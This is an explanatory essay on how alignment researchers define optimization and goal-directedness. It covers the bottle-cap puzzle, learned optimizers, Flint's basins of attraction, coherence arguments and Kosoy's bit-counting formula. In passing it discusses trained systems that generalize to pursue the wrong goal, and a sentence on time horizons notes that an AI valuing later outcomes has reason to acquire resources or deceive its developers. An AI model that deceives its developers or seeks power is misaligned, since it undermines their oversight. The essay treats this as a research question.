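*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained networks that are themselves optimizers, used the bottle cap to motivate the same move. Its definition requires a system to search internally through a space of possibilities for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective function. A chess program that examines thousands of moves and scores the resulting positions meets this definition, but a bottle cap doesn't, because it doesn't search for anything.

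Critics replied that humans don't satisfy the definition either. Presumably no part of the brain stores an objective function that the rest tries to maximize. The definition avoids counting the bottle cap as an optimizer, but it also excludes the gardener, about whom our intuitions are much stronger.

The critics also argued that the definition misses part of the danger it was meant to capture. In a simple training environment with keys and chests, a small neural network can learn to go to the nearest key. It then behaves like a system that maximizes keys, although it only passes its input through a few layers and does no explicit search. If the worry is that a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong thing, this network is a small example. The critics suggested dropping the defined term and referring to "malign generalization" instead.

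Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, agreed with the critique and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. He disclosed that the critique was written right after a conversation with him, so the two opinions are not independent. A defender of the paper could reply that the definition picks out one class of systems worth studying and was not meant to cover people. That reply is legitimate, but it means the paper's warnings apply only to AI systems that search in this way.

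### Flint's basin of attraction

In June 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition that can be applied without removing the optimizer or looking inside it. It treats the optimizer and its surroundings as a single physical system. That system is an "optimizing system" if it tends to move from any configuration in one set (the basin of attraction) into a smaller set within it (the target set), even when something disturbs it along the way.

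One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2),

which brings (x² − 2)² closer to zero. The first step gives 1.004. If someone pauses the program and changes the estimate to 3, the next step gives 2.916, and the program works its way back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such an intrusion.

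Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin. Trying a few extreme values, similar to Wentworth's wiggle check, shows that this basin is too large. From −1 the program settles on −1.414. From 0 it stops at once because the slope there is zero. From 100 the first step leads to about −3,899, and the numbers then grow without limit. The program reliably reaches 1.414 only from starting points between roughly 0 and 15.9. The definition still holds, because a basin need not include every starting point, but the mentee would have to correct the claim about this program.

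The bottle cap fails Flint's test. If the target is all the water being inside the bottle, the system stays there once it starts there, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. The basin is therefore no larger than the target. Flint suggests measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the basin (B) with the size of the target (T). If we take a logarithm as Yudkowsky does, the cap scores log₂(B/T) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

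A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out that Flint had chosen B himself, and asked what would happen with a larger B. If the bottle is in a sealed room and B includes every arrangement of the water in the room, an ordinary cap still fails. A special cap that let molecules in but not out would eventually collect all the water and pass, though by the second law of thermodynamics it would need a source of power. This is a good result for the definition, because the classification changes when the behaviour changes.

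Flint accepts that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system. But he rejects the question of whether the person's liver is the part that optimizes, just as he would reject the question of whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. He gives a growing tree as another case with no separate optimizer, since it recovers from losing branches but no part of it optimizes the rest. Rejecting the question avoids the absurd verdict that the liver is an optimizer, but it gives little help to someone in Filan's position, who has a particular piece of code and wants to know whether it is an optimizer.

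### Balls, puddles and large variables

A ball in a bowl passes Flint's test. It rolls to the bottom from any point inside the bowl, and if someone pushes it partway up the side, it rolls down again. Flint accepts this and calls it weak optimization. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with more kinds of disturbance, such as a barrier across the ball's path. He regards the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

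In the comments, Chantiel argued that water in a bottle cap might also count as an optimizing system, because the cap tends to end up dry from many starting states. Flint's essay had set aside the universe's drift towards disorder as at most an extremely weak case of optimization, but in a sealed container the vapour might condense into a puddle no more disordered than the original water. Flint also couldn't exclude everything that increases disorder in its surroundings, because people and robots do that too.

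Flint replied that the original example was about a cap on a bottle, not water in a cap. But he agreed that a container designed to evaporate water poured anywhere in it and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system, comparable to a ball rolling downhill and with nothing resembling agency. The objection therefore added another odd case of the kind Flint had already accepted, but didn't show that the definition misclassifies Filan's bottle cap.

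Another objection is that enlarging the basin can raise the score without making the task harder. Consider a program that keeps setting a variable to 0. If the variable has 8 bits, the basin contains 256 values and the target contains one, so the score is 8 bits, as high as for the person with the switches. If the variable has 64 bits, the score is 64 bits. The critic suggested choosing the set of configurations by some standard of simplicity, but doubted that two observers would always arrive at similar scores.

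The definition is also too narrow for some cases. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because at any speed they would still try to go faster. Flint considered replacing the target with a ranking of states, but was wary because any behaviour fits some ranking. Another reader described a program that uses calculus to find the minimum of a function. To minimize (x − 3)², it sets the derivative 2(x − 3) to zero and gets x = 3. The program solves an optimization problem without producing a sequence of improving estimates that could be disturbed.

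A later reviewer noted that Flint had essentially rediscovered the "attractor" from dynamical systems theory, and that his clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbed system that remains in the basin is starting from another point in it. The reviewer's more serious complaint was that treating the danger of AI as a danger of optimizing systems in general puts it in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The reviewer would add learning to the definition of an agent, so that an agent can steer many worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

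### Optimizers that make no difference

The bottle cap shows that definitions based on removal include too much. Filan later realized that they also leave out real optimizers, and *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* shows this using a type of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. In one such experiment, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She could not have done otherwise, yet she seems responsible because the chip never intervened.

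In Filan's version, he is playing Go reasonably well, imagining the consequences of each move and choosing the ones that make winning more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that Filan wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99%. Removing Filan then raises his side's chance of winning by 39 percentage points, so by the definition he is optimizing to lose. The gardener with the waiting list did not meet the definition for the same reason.

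One reader doubted that the Go example succeeds. If Filan cared only about his side winning, he should have let Shin play, so he failed to optimize for that goal by keeping his seat. Perhaps his goal was to win by himself, or to have fun. But this reply could make any behaviour optimal for some goal, so the reader also required goals to be simple. The reader recognized that the reply doesn't account for Filan's ignorance either, since someone who doesn't know that Shin is there can't be blamed for not letting him play.

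Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, at least when the opponent is weaker. If someone moves a few stones, the game still tends towards a win for Filan's side, and Shin's presence strengthens that tendency. But the definition gives this answer by applying to the whole scene, so the scene would also count as an optimizing system if Filan were moving at random and Shin were ready to take over.

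### Live wires and foam dishes

Philosophers ran into the same two errors when they tried to define dispositions (properties such as fragility and solubility) by what an object would do. Tugby compares this debate with the one about goals, and several of his examples also match the optimization cases.

By one definition, a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a machine that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, but the current would never flow. Shin does the same to the removal test, because carrying out the test triggers something that changes its result. A second kind of counterexample leaves the object alone and blocks the effect from outside. A uranium pile above critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods inserted into it prevent one by absorbing the radiation.

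Other cases satisfy the definition without having the property. David Lewis described a foam dish that isn't fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck. Someone nearby hates the noise and would tear the dish apart if they heard it. The dish would therefore break if struck, so it is fragile by the simple definition. The bottle cap is similar, because its presence makes the same difference an optimizer's would, but for an unrelated reason.

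More recent work on dispositions requires an object to behave in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases, not just one. Filan received a similar suggestion, which was to imagine a superintelligent bottle cap determined to stay on its bottle. It would stay on even when clever people tried to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on in a much narrower range of conditions. Testing many cases makes a single odd machine or bystander matter less. But someone has to decide which proportion is suitable, and Tugby notes that critics have called this account trivial too.

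Philosophers who believe that dispositions are real properties hold instead that facts about what an object would do may be symptoms of a disposition without being what the disposition consists in. The mentee could similarly treat the comparison with and without a system as evidence of optimization rather than as its definition. Testing for a backup like Shin would then be part of checking the evidence.

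### When to accept an odd verdict

When Filan looked back at his post, he knew of no definition that let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimizer. Dovetail considers finding a formal definition one of its core research problems, and its page *Defining optimization* lists four difficult cases.

The first is the trivial target, since one can claim that any system was optimizing for exactly what happened. Dovetail doesn't think this is a serious problem for the definitions, but expects a good definition to clarify it.

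Another edge case is the ergodic system, which eventually spreads out over all its possible states. Physical systems often follow laws of this kind, so in the very long run nothing stays in a small target set. Yet people and other apparent optimizers exist in the meantime, so Dovetail concludes that optimization can be temporary. Flint had similarly suggested specifying a time limit or assuming an outside source of power.

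The bottle cap is also on the list, and Dovetail would not call it an optimizer, or the capped bottle an optimizing system.

Most attempts to define optimization include simple attractors, such as the ball in the bowl, although people are usually interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Dovetail decides to "bite this bullet" and count attractors as optimizers. It expects the more interesting optimizers to be the ones it calls agents.

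Counting the ball as an optimizer is defensible. Intuitions about the ball are weak, and it qualifies because it returns to the same place after a disturbance, the same feature that makes the definition work for builders and dogs. Excluding it would take an extra clause with no other purpose. But Dovetail wants a definition because it sees powerful AI systems as dangerous for their ability to strongly optimize their surroundings. Once balls count as optimizers, that argument depends on "strongly" and "agent", and both need definitions of their own.

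A mentee could defend the first definition in the same way, by accepting that bottle caps are optimizers. The intuition is firmer in this case, since Filan, Flint and Dovetail all deny that a bottle cap is an optimizer even though they disagree about much else. Accepting the cap would also mean accepting almost any solid object, because nearly everything keeps something higher than it would otherwise be. The definition would avoid the counterexample, but it could no longer help anyone decide which AI systems to worry about.

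A subtler way to protect a definition is to wait for an objection, then choose the system's boundary, target and disturbances to get whichever verdict is needed. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. The Johns Hopkins researcher replied that the satellite qualifies if the target is a pile of scorched junk on the Earth's surface, since air resistance gradually brings it down from many different orbits. The answer also depends on whether air resistance is part of the system or an outside disturbance. A mentor can prevent after-the-fact choices by having the mentee write down the boundary, the target and the disturbances that count before they discuss whether the satellite is an optimizer.

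## Definitions that everything satisfies: goals as utility functions

A mentee who has to write down a target in advance may write it as a utility function. This can easily lead to the definition under which the falling stone had a goal, that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximizes some utility function. Every system satisfies this definition, even though it looks precise and is backed by theorems.

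The theorems are part of what alignment researchers call coherence arguments. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco ends up back at the start and $150 poorer, when staying put was free. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, one of which rules out such circular preferences, chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimization removes any violation humans could predict, so a very capable AI system should look to us as if it maximizes expected utility.

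### One function for every history

Rohin Shah, who sided with the critics of the internal-search definition of optimization, had earlier shown how little this requires. Take a machine that moves left (L) or right (R) at each of three steps. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. Suppose it produces LRL, and define

u(LRL) = 1, and u = 0 for the other seven sequences.

The machine reached the highest available value, so it maximized u. If it had produced RRR, it would have maximized a function that assigns 1 only to RRR. Each of the eight sequences is optimal for its own function, so the definition excludes none of them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the resulting history above every other.

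Picking out one of these eight functions takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as listing three left-or-right moves, so the "goal" is only the list of moves under another name. It also doesn't help predict the machine's fourth move, because the functions for LRLL and LRLR both fit the first three moves and nothing favours one over the other.

Shah's own version applies to policies. The utility function assigns 1 to each step where the system takes the action its policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 to every other step. It also covers situations that never arise. One of his readers noticed that this function needs a correction if an action can end the run early. Suppose the policy stops a three-step run after one step and scores 1. Another policy that doesn't stop scores 0 at the first step, but may then take the actions the original policy prescribes for the remaining two steps and score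 2. The function must therefore assign 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates the argument with two premises. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. Shah's example for the second premise is a robot that twitches constantly, like a random number generator wired to motors. If the robot breaks down and stops twitching, that also maximizes its utility function, which gives the highest value to breaking down at exactly that moment. A robot like this has no reason to resist being switched off.

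Defenders of the older argument reply that real systems won't have such preferences. Training usually grades later outcomes, so it would weed out a system that kept paying to travel in circles. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also argues against Shah's conclusion. But the claim about training is an additional premise that doesn't follow from the theorems. That is enough reason for a mentee to reject the definition, even if most powerful AI systems turn out to have goals.

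### Only simple functions

The obvious repair is to ban contrived functions by limiting their description length. A run of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and Shah's function for a typical one takes about 100 bits to describe. Suppose the mentee allows only functions that can be described in at most 20 bits. There are 2²¹ − 1 strings of that length or shorter, so at most about two million functions are allowed. If each has a single best history, at most about two million histories can qualify, and the definition now excludes nearly all of them.

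Some functions have more than one best history, though. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall an old result from that field that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. This function is also about as simple as a function can be, so it passes the 20-bit limit, and all 2¹⁰⁰ histories satisfy the definition again.

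The mentee can also require the function to rank some available behaviour below what the system did. That excludes the zero function, but not a function that assigns 1 to every move to the left. A machine that only ever moves left maximizes this function, yet Shah would not call it goal-directed. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which we can read as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°". Requiring goals to be simple excludes long, contrived ones, but not short, silly ones like these.

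A goal can also be simple and sensible but out of reach. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses this to criticize a behavioural definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which measures goal-directedness by how well we can predict a system by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. If the goal is to get cheese and the system can't reach any, walking about at random gets as much cheese as any other behaviour. A stone that can't move also gets as much cheese as it can. However, MacDermott and colleagues' definition comes with a proposition that a system is never goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect. That may rule out the stone, depending on what exactly "affect" means.

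### What the observer finds relevant

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo points out that the axioms behind utility functions concern preferences between hypothetical gambles at a single moment, whereas arguments about AI concern what a system does over time. To connect the two, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome.

If an outcome is a whole history of the world, no behaviour is ever incoherent, because the traveller can be said to prefer histories that go round in a circle. The traveller's behaviour looks inconsistent if an outcome is instead a snapshot of the world at one instant, since the traveller paid to leave San Francisco and then paid to be there again. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a strict form of the snapshot definition, in which only the state at some final time has value.

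Ngo thinks snapshots of the world at a single moment are too narrow to define goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single snapshot would show whether she succeeded, since the records may be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had already played the rest.

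Defining utility over snapshots is also too permissive. The traveller returns to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip, so the two snapshots differ and the choices are consistent after all. If the state includes a complete record of past events, a utility function of the final state alone can match Shah's function exactly by assigning 1 to the state whose record shows the actual history.

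People ignore such differences in ordinary life. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though accepting the second time leaves them with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. The natural fix is to count only the features that observers find relevant. If the only features are which city the traveller is in and how much money they have, and more money is better, then no fixed ranking of snapshots makes the traveller's circle a good choice, so the definition now excludes some behaviour.

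No coherence theorem picks out the features humans consider important, and a system could care enormously about the rustling of leaves. Ngo concluded that the claim about coherent AI systems is non-trivial only relative to those features. He preferred to drop it as a prediction and use Shah's informal "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. He has since noted that he is no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence are useful, although he stands by his general argument.

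Abel and colleagues argue that judgements about agency unavoidably depend on the observer. In their view, the observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, how to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call the choice of these assumptions, or frame, arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical and they leave a formal proof to later work. They also suggest that one might choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains. If that works, the choice is less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim, though two inspectors of the same AI system could still disagree because they started from different lists of relevant features.

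### The system's own concepts

Ngo later suggested formulating a system's goals in terms of the system's own concepts. A dog with some concept of its ball can have the goal of fetching it, while a stone has no concepts and so has no goals. The definition also rules out Shah's function, unless the system somehow represents that entire history. The observer also no longer chooses which features are relevant.

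This definition shifts the difficulty to defining "concept". If any internal state that varies with the surroundings counts as a concept, then a stone has a concept of sunshine because it warms in the sun. A stricter standard risks excluding simple animals that seem to pursue food.

Even for a system that clearly represents things, reading off its goals is hard. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* gives the example of a mouse's brain, which may contain no utility function, only learned estimates of how good each situation is. These estimates mix what the mouse wants with what helps it get there. For example, suppose an agent starts at a junction and must permanently choose left or right. If it values left at 3 and right at 5, it must value the junction at 5, because it can choose the better option. Someone who finds these three numbers inside the agent might wrongly conclude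 that it likes junctions. To find the goal, they first have to work out which values are free and which follow from the others, and the answer depends on the architecture.

### A shorter explanation than the mechanism

Rogers's definition, on which goals have to explain an agent's behaviour more simply than a mechanical description does, suggests another repair. A goal counts only if it saves bits. The machine that produced LRL fails, because its goal and its list of moves both take 3 bits. (Programs can make such comparisons automatically: *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes one by Orseau and colleagues that infers whether an observed system is an agent or "just a device".)

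However, "search for the action that is best for U, and take it" is itself a mechanism. If stating the goal and the system's beliefs takes 20 bits and a general search routine takes 15, then a mechanical description of 35 bits exists. Describing the system by its goal can therefore save at most 15 bits, and that limit is the same for every system that searches. By this measure, a chess program has hardly more of a goal than a twitching robot.

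Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, noticed this obstacle. She first concluded that a definition has to penalize computing time and memory as well as description length. She then found that penalizing description length alone can be enough if the agent's task is so hard that no program finds the best policy. In that case the 35-bit description doesn't exist, and only a long program can do well.

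*The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* gives her formula. For a policy π,

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ such that E_M[U | π′] ≥ E_M[U | π].

K is description length, and U is a candidate goal written as a utility function. M is a universal programming language that fixes a prior, which is the probability the agent initially assigns to each environment it might be in. Environments with shorter descriptions in M get higher probabilities. π′ must achieve at least as much expected utility as π. "Sup" is the highest value over all pairs of goal and prior, or the limit the values approach if there is no highest value.

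In words, choose a goal and a prior, find the shortest policy that does at least as well as the observed one, and subtract the cost of stating the goal and the prior. If stating them takes 20 bits and the shortest policy that does as well takes 50, the score for that pair is

50 − 20 = 30 bits.

g(π) is the highest score over all pairs, so it is at least 30. Doing this well takes 30 more bits than defining "well", and Kosoy treats this surplus as a sign of agency.

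Suppose the observed policy takes 50 bits to describe and someone proposes Shah's function as its goal. Describing which actions the function rewards requires describing the policy, so K(U, M) is about 50 bits or slightly more. The shortest policy that does as well as the observed one takes at most 50 bits, since the observed policy itself qualifies. The score is therefore about 50 − 50 = 0, or a little less.

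The same subtraction also handles the other trivial cases. Under the zero function, every policy does as well as the observed one, including the shortest policy, so both terms are only a few bits. Under the stone's goal of getting cheese, the shortest policy also does as well as any other, but describing cheese takes bits, so the score is negative. A machine that always moves left scores close to zero for any goal, because g(π) can't exceed K(π) by more than a small constant.

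A working thermostat also has a one-line policy, so it scores almost as low as a broken one. The low score is acceptable if the definition is meant to pick out intelligent agents, but it is a counterexample for a mentee who thinks a thermostat has a simple goal. Shimi and two colleagues reviewed an earlier version of Kosoy's definition alongside several competing definitions.

### What remains open

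Description length depends on the language, as Rogers found. Changing the language used for K shifts the score by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This hardly matters for scores in the millions, but in the toy calculation a 40-bit translator could cancel all 30 bits.

Nobody can compute the score either, so the formula can define agency but doesn't provide a test for it. No program can find the shortest description of every object, and expected utility under Kosoy's prior is also uncomputable.

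One reader of Kosoy's agenda raised a more damaging problem, that some very strong optimizers may score low. A program can approximate the best policy for U by searching for up to n steps. Its length is roughly the number of bits needed to specify U, the search routine and n. But fast-growing functions make it possible to specify enormous numbers in very few bits. If the goal and prior take 20 bits, the search routine 15 and n 5, a 40-bit program does as well as the observed policy, and the score for that goal is at most 20 however large the search. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regards the version that ignores computing resources as a toy model.

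Kosoy had also conjectured that a policy with an infinite score, the ideal case, essentially determines its own utility function. A reader asked about a program that plays Go, where changing the value of some weird position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't change the winning strategy. She agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because one can freely change the function's values after an action the policy never takes. Weaker versions may still be true.

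### Building the laziest thing that passes

The zero function, the stone and the list of moves all come from one procedure, which a mentor can apply to any definition. The mentor picks something with no plausible claim to the concept, then settles whatever the definition leaves open, such as the utility function, the prior or the boundary, in the way that best helps it pass. If it passes, the mentor asks which clause should have excluded it. Sometimes a clause was meant to exclude it but is too weak, as with a simplicity limit that admits the zero function. In other cases no clause addresses the difference between the example and a real instance of the concept, so tightening an existing limit will not help.

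One version of Kosoy's definition penalizes computing time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a huge number has a very short name, that finding one of its prime factors takes years of computing, and that one such factor is printed on a card. The candidate goal is to display a prime factor of that number, and stating this goal together with the prior takes 60 bits. If the penalty on computing time is large enough, storing the factor is penalized less than computing it, and storing it takes 470 bits. The card therefore scores 470 − 60 = 410.

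The version that ignores computation gives the card a score of about zero, because a short program can try every divisor. It also underrates programs that search. Counting computation raises those programs' scores to reflect the work they do, but it also raises the card's score for work that somebody else did, just as the bottle cap's score reflects its designer's work.

The clause comparing the card with other policies should have excluded it, but that clause compares only results, and this goal never requires a system to respond to anything. The mentee could require goals for which the best action depends on what the system observes, such as factoring whichever number appears on a screen. The card then fails as soon as the number changes, and the mentor next proposes an indexed book of printed factors.

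## Five tests for definitions of goal-directedness

Looking for the most trivial thing that meets a definition exposes one loophole at a time. A mentor can also list beforehand what any acceptable definition must do. For goal-directedness, the fullest such list seems to be in a literature review by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman. They wanted something firmer than Rohin Shah's posts, which had drawn attention to the concept but relied on what he called "fuzzy intuitions".

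The tests are based on intuitions that recur in work on AI alignment, philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, grouped into five topics. Each topic has one test that could count against a proposed definition. Vanessa Kosoy suggested treating the intuitions as data, so a theorist who rejects one intuition needs a definition that does well on most of the others.

The reviewers don't claim that a definition must pass the tests. Shah's newsletter first summarized them as five properties that "should be true" of a goal-directed system. Shah changed the wording after Shimi objected that the team had only extracted the properties from the literature to force people to discuss them. A mentee whose definition fails a test should therefore explain why, but doesn't necessarily need a new definition.

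### What the tests require

**Restricted goals.** A definition can't count every utility function as a goal, because by Shah's construction every system would then have one. It can restrict the functions or define goals in other terms, such as the system's own concepts. It is hard to say which goals should count. Shah wanted to include "human well-being" but not "pick actions that start with the letter A". A program could search its options for such actions, so a definition that accepts any search for the highest-scoring action fails this test. Another proposal accepts a utility function only if the system's available actions systematically change the function's expected value. This excludes the function that is zero everywhere, but it still accepts the letter-A goal, because choosing "advance" scores higher than choosing "retreat".

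**Explanation and prediction.** A definition should come with a way to explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the more this explanation should improve on a mechanical one. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, we predict a chess computer's moves by following the currents through its circuits. With the design stance, we treat it as a program whose parts have functions. With the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs about the board and a desire to win, and predict that it will act rationally on them. We may not foresee its next move this way, but we can expect it to avoid terrible moves and beat most people.

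People can attribute a desire to any object, so the attribution has to improve prediction. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of a kicked football. Like Morgan Rogers's falling ball, the football is easier to describe mechanically than by a goal, so a definition that gives it the goal of reaching the net fails the test.

**Generalization.** A goal-directed system should adapt when its surroundings change. Psychologists have contrasted goal-directed behaviour with habit for more than 50 years. Habits are automatic and take little effort, but they are inflexible. For example, a commuter may drive to the old office the week after the firm has moved. A delivery robot that plans its route and one that replays a recorded route can perform equally well until someone locks a door along the way. A definition that only scores how well past behaviour served a goal can't distinguish the two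 robots before then. The reviewers found nobody who denied that goal-directedness implies adaptation, provided the system has some competence.

**Longer time horizons.** More goal-directed systems should have longer-term goals. This test has the weakest support of the five because it comes almost entirely from alignment research. Neuroscientists and Dennett allow goals to be long-term but don't require it. Alignment researchers care about time horizons because a system has little reason to acquire resources or deceive its developers unless it values later outcomes. A definition fails this test if it considers only what a system achieves in the next second. The reviewers kept the test even though they doubted that it applied outside alignment. Yet they left out self-awareness because only one of their sources required it.

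**Efficiency, with minimal success.** The reviewers separate how far a system can get towards its goal from how directly it pursues that goal. Only the second should increase with goal-directedness. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a grandmaster does, and Dennett would attribute the difference to their beliefs about the game. Rogers took the same view of the zebra and the crocodile. Behavioural definitions still need the system to have a little success, because otherwise nobody could tell what its goal was. Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system would fail this test if used to define goal-directedness, because it requires the system to tend towards its target.

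The demand for efficiency is also open to challenge. Jessica Taylor proposed "quantilizers", which pick at random from the best few per cent of actions. Suppose a paperclip factory has 1,000 possible plans, all equally likely under the starting distribution. A maximizer takes the best one, while a quantilizer set to 10% draws from the best 100. The quantilizer would probably still run a good factory, but would choose any particular extreme plan only one time in 100. It is less goal-directed than the maximizer under this test, but the reviewers recognize that one could instead call it equally goal-directed and less dangerous.

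### Four proposals scored

Three of the four proposals that the reviewers scored are Dennett's intentional stance, a version of it that uses utility functions, and Kosoy's formula, which asks how many bits a policy must have beyond those that describe its goal and prior. The fourth is Richard Ngo's list of six abilities, which he wrote to work out which AI systems would seek power as a means to other ends:

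- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence, or being internally unified behind the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, or adapting plans as circumstances change.

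Ngo offers the list as a starting point, and each ability comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist because it sends drivers around congestion. Humans are not fully coherent when their impulses conflict with their plans.

Ngo looks at a system's reasoning because behaviour alone can hide important differences between systems. The Go program AlphaGo searches through many possible games, but one of its neural networks also plays very well without that search. An observer might not be able to tell the two apart by their moves, but knowing which one searches helps to predict what each will do in an unfamiliar position. Ngo also doubts that the intentional stance will work for a network with a trillion parameters, because the stance requires prior knowledge of which goals are likely.

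The reviewers gave their verdicts in prose, and the table condenses them.

| Proposal | Restricted goals | Explanation | Generalization | Longer horizon | Efficiency, minimal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Fails | Passes | Passes | Not addressed | Passes |
| Version with utility functions | Passes if someone can define simplicity | Passes | Passes | Not addressed | Passes |
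| Ngo's six criteria | Unclear | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Kosoy's definition | No clear verdict | Doubtful | Passes | Not addressed | Passes |

Dennett's definition fails the first test because it relies on the everyday notion of desire and doesn't specify what can be a goal. The reviewers think its main problem is that it has no formal version. "Better explained" could mean explained more accurately or with less computation, and it is unclear how many errors an explanation may contain. People are also too ready to use the intentional stance. Users became attached to ELIZA, a program that posed as a psychologist, although it only spotted keywords and turned their sentences into questions.

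*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests the version with utility functions, in which a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe it is as maximizing a utility function. This rules out Shah's construction, but the score on the first test is conditional because nobody has settled how to measure simplicity. The reviewers discussed only the first test separately for this version, so the table uses Dennett's scores for the other four. Shah was more generous and thought this version did well on all five.

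Ngo's definition has an unclear result on the first test because it makes goals depend on the system's own concepts, which are hard to determine. It passes the horizon test because scale is one of its criteria.

The reviewers noted only that Kosoy defines goals as pairs of a utility function and a prior, without judging whether that is restrictive enough. Subtracting the goal's description length removes the trivial cases, which counts in her favour. It is doubtful that a high score means the goal explains the policy, because the score sets a minimum length for the policy but no maximum. Suppose a robot scores 30 bits for some goal, and someone adds a long, random pattern of blinking lights that doesn't affect the goal. The robot still scores 30 because it achieves as much as before, but the goal explains none of the blinking.

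Kosoy's definition does best on efficiency because of a short proof she gave the reviewers. For example, suppose two policies have the same goal, stating the goal and prior takes 20 bits, and the policies score 30 and 25. Any policy that does as well as the first must then be at least 20 + 30 = 50 bits long. Some 45-bit policy does as well as the second, but it is too short to match the first, so the second policy must achieve less than the first. The proof doesn't apply to policies whose scores come from different goals.

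The reviewers named the utility version and Kosoy's definition as the most promising, even though Ngo's clearly passes more of the tests. They objected that Ngo's definition describes how goal-directedness arises more than what it implies about behaviour. A mentor who adopts the checklist should therefore not add up the passes, since the reviewers also cared about things that none of the tests measure.

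### Usage or the argument

Evan Hubinger, Robert Miles, Daniel Kokotajlo, Shah, Ngo and Kosoy commented on drafts. Besides Kosoy's proof, the final text includes an objection from Shah. He accepted that the discussion of explanation captured what people mean by goals, but he wanted a definition that would help him understand AI risk and didn't think this one could reveal much about it. The reviewers replied that people's intuitions are better calibrated for systems they can explain by goals, so scenarios about such systems deserve more credence. This supports trusting predictions about these systems, but it doesn't show that the systems are more dangerous.

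In the comments, Kokotajlo objected to the whole method. He would look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and if none exists, "great! Those arguments are wrong then." Shah took a similar position in his newsletter. He thought the five properties might help find a definition, but he would choose between candidates by how well the risk argument works with them.

Shimi agreed that the research should end by assessing those arguments, but thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no suitable property exists. He preferred to formalize the cluster of ideas people already have and then use the result in the arguments. If the arguments failed, he would count that as strong evidence against them in general. He called this a bet, and expected the arguments to survive. Kokotajlo answered that trying hard to find a concept that makes the arguments work, and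 failing, would be better evidence against them.

Shimi then wrote a post against this "backward approach" of starting from the risk arguments. He had tried it on Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems with goals will improve themselves because doing so helps them reach almost any goal. The only assumption he found about goal-directed systems was that they do things that clearly help them reach their goals. That was the intuition he had hoped to clarify, so he concluded that theorists should test definitions against intuitions first and the risk arguments second. Kokotajlo worried that the first step might rule out a definition that worked well in the arguments. Shimi conceded that such a definition would be fine even if it contradicted some intuitions.

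Ngo questioned whether the two approaches were distinct, because someone who uses only intuitions about humans will miss important ideas, while using intuitions about superintelligent machines already involves thinking about the risk. He doesn't expect agency to have a formal definition any more than tables or democracy do. He would treat it as a cluster of traits, identify those that add much danger but little capability, and look for ways to train AI systems without them.

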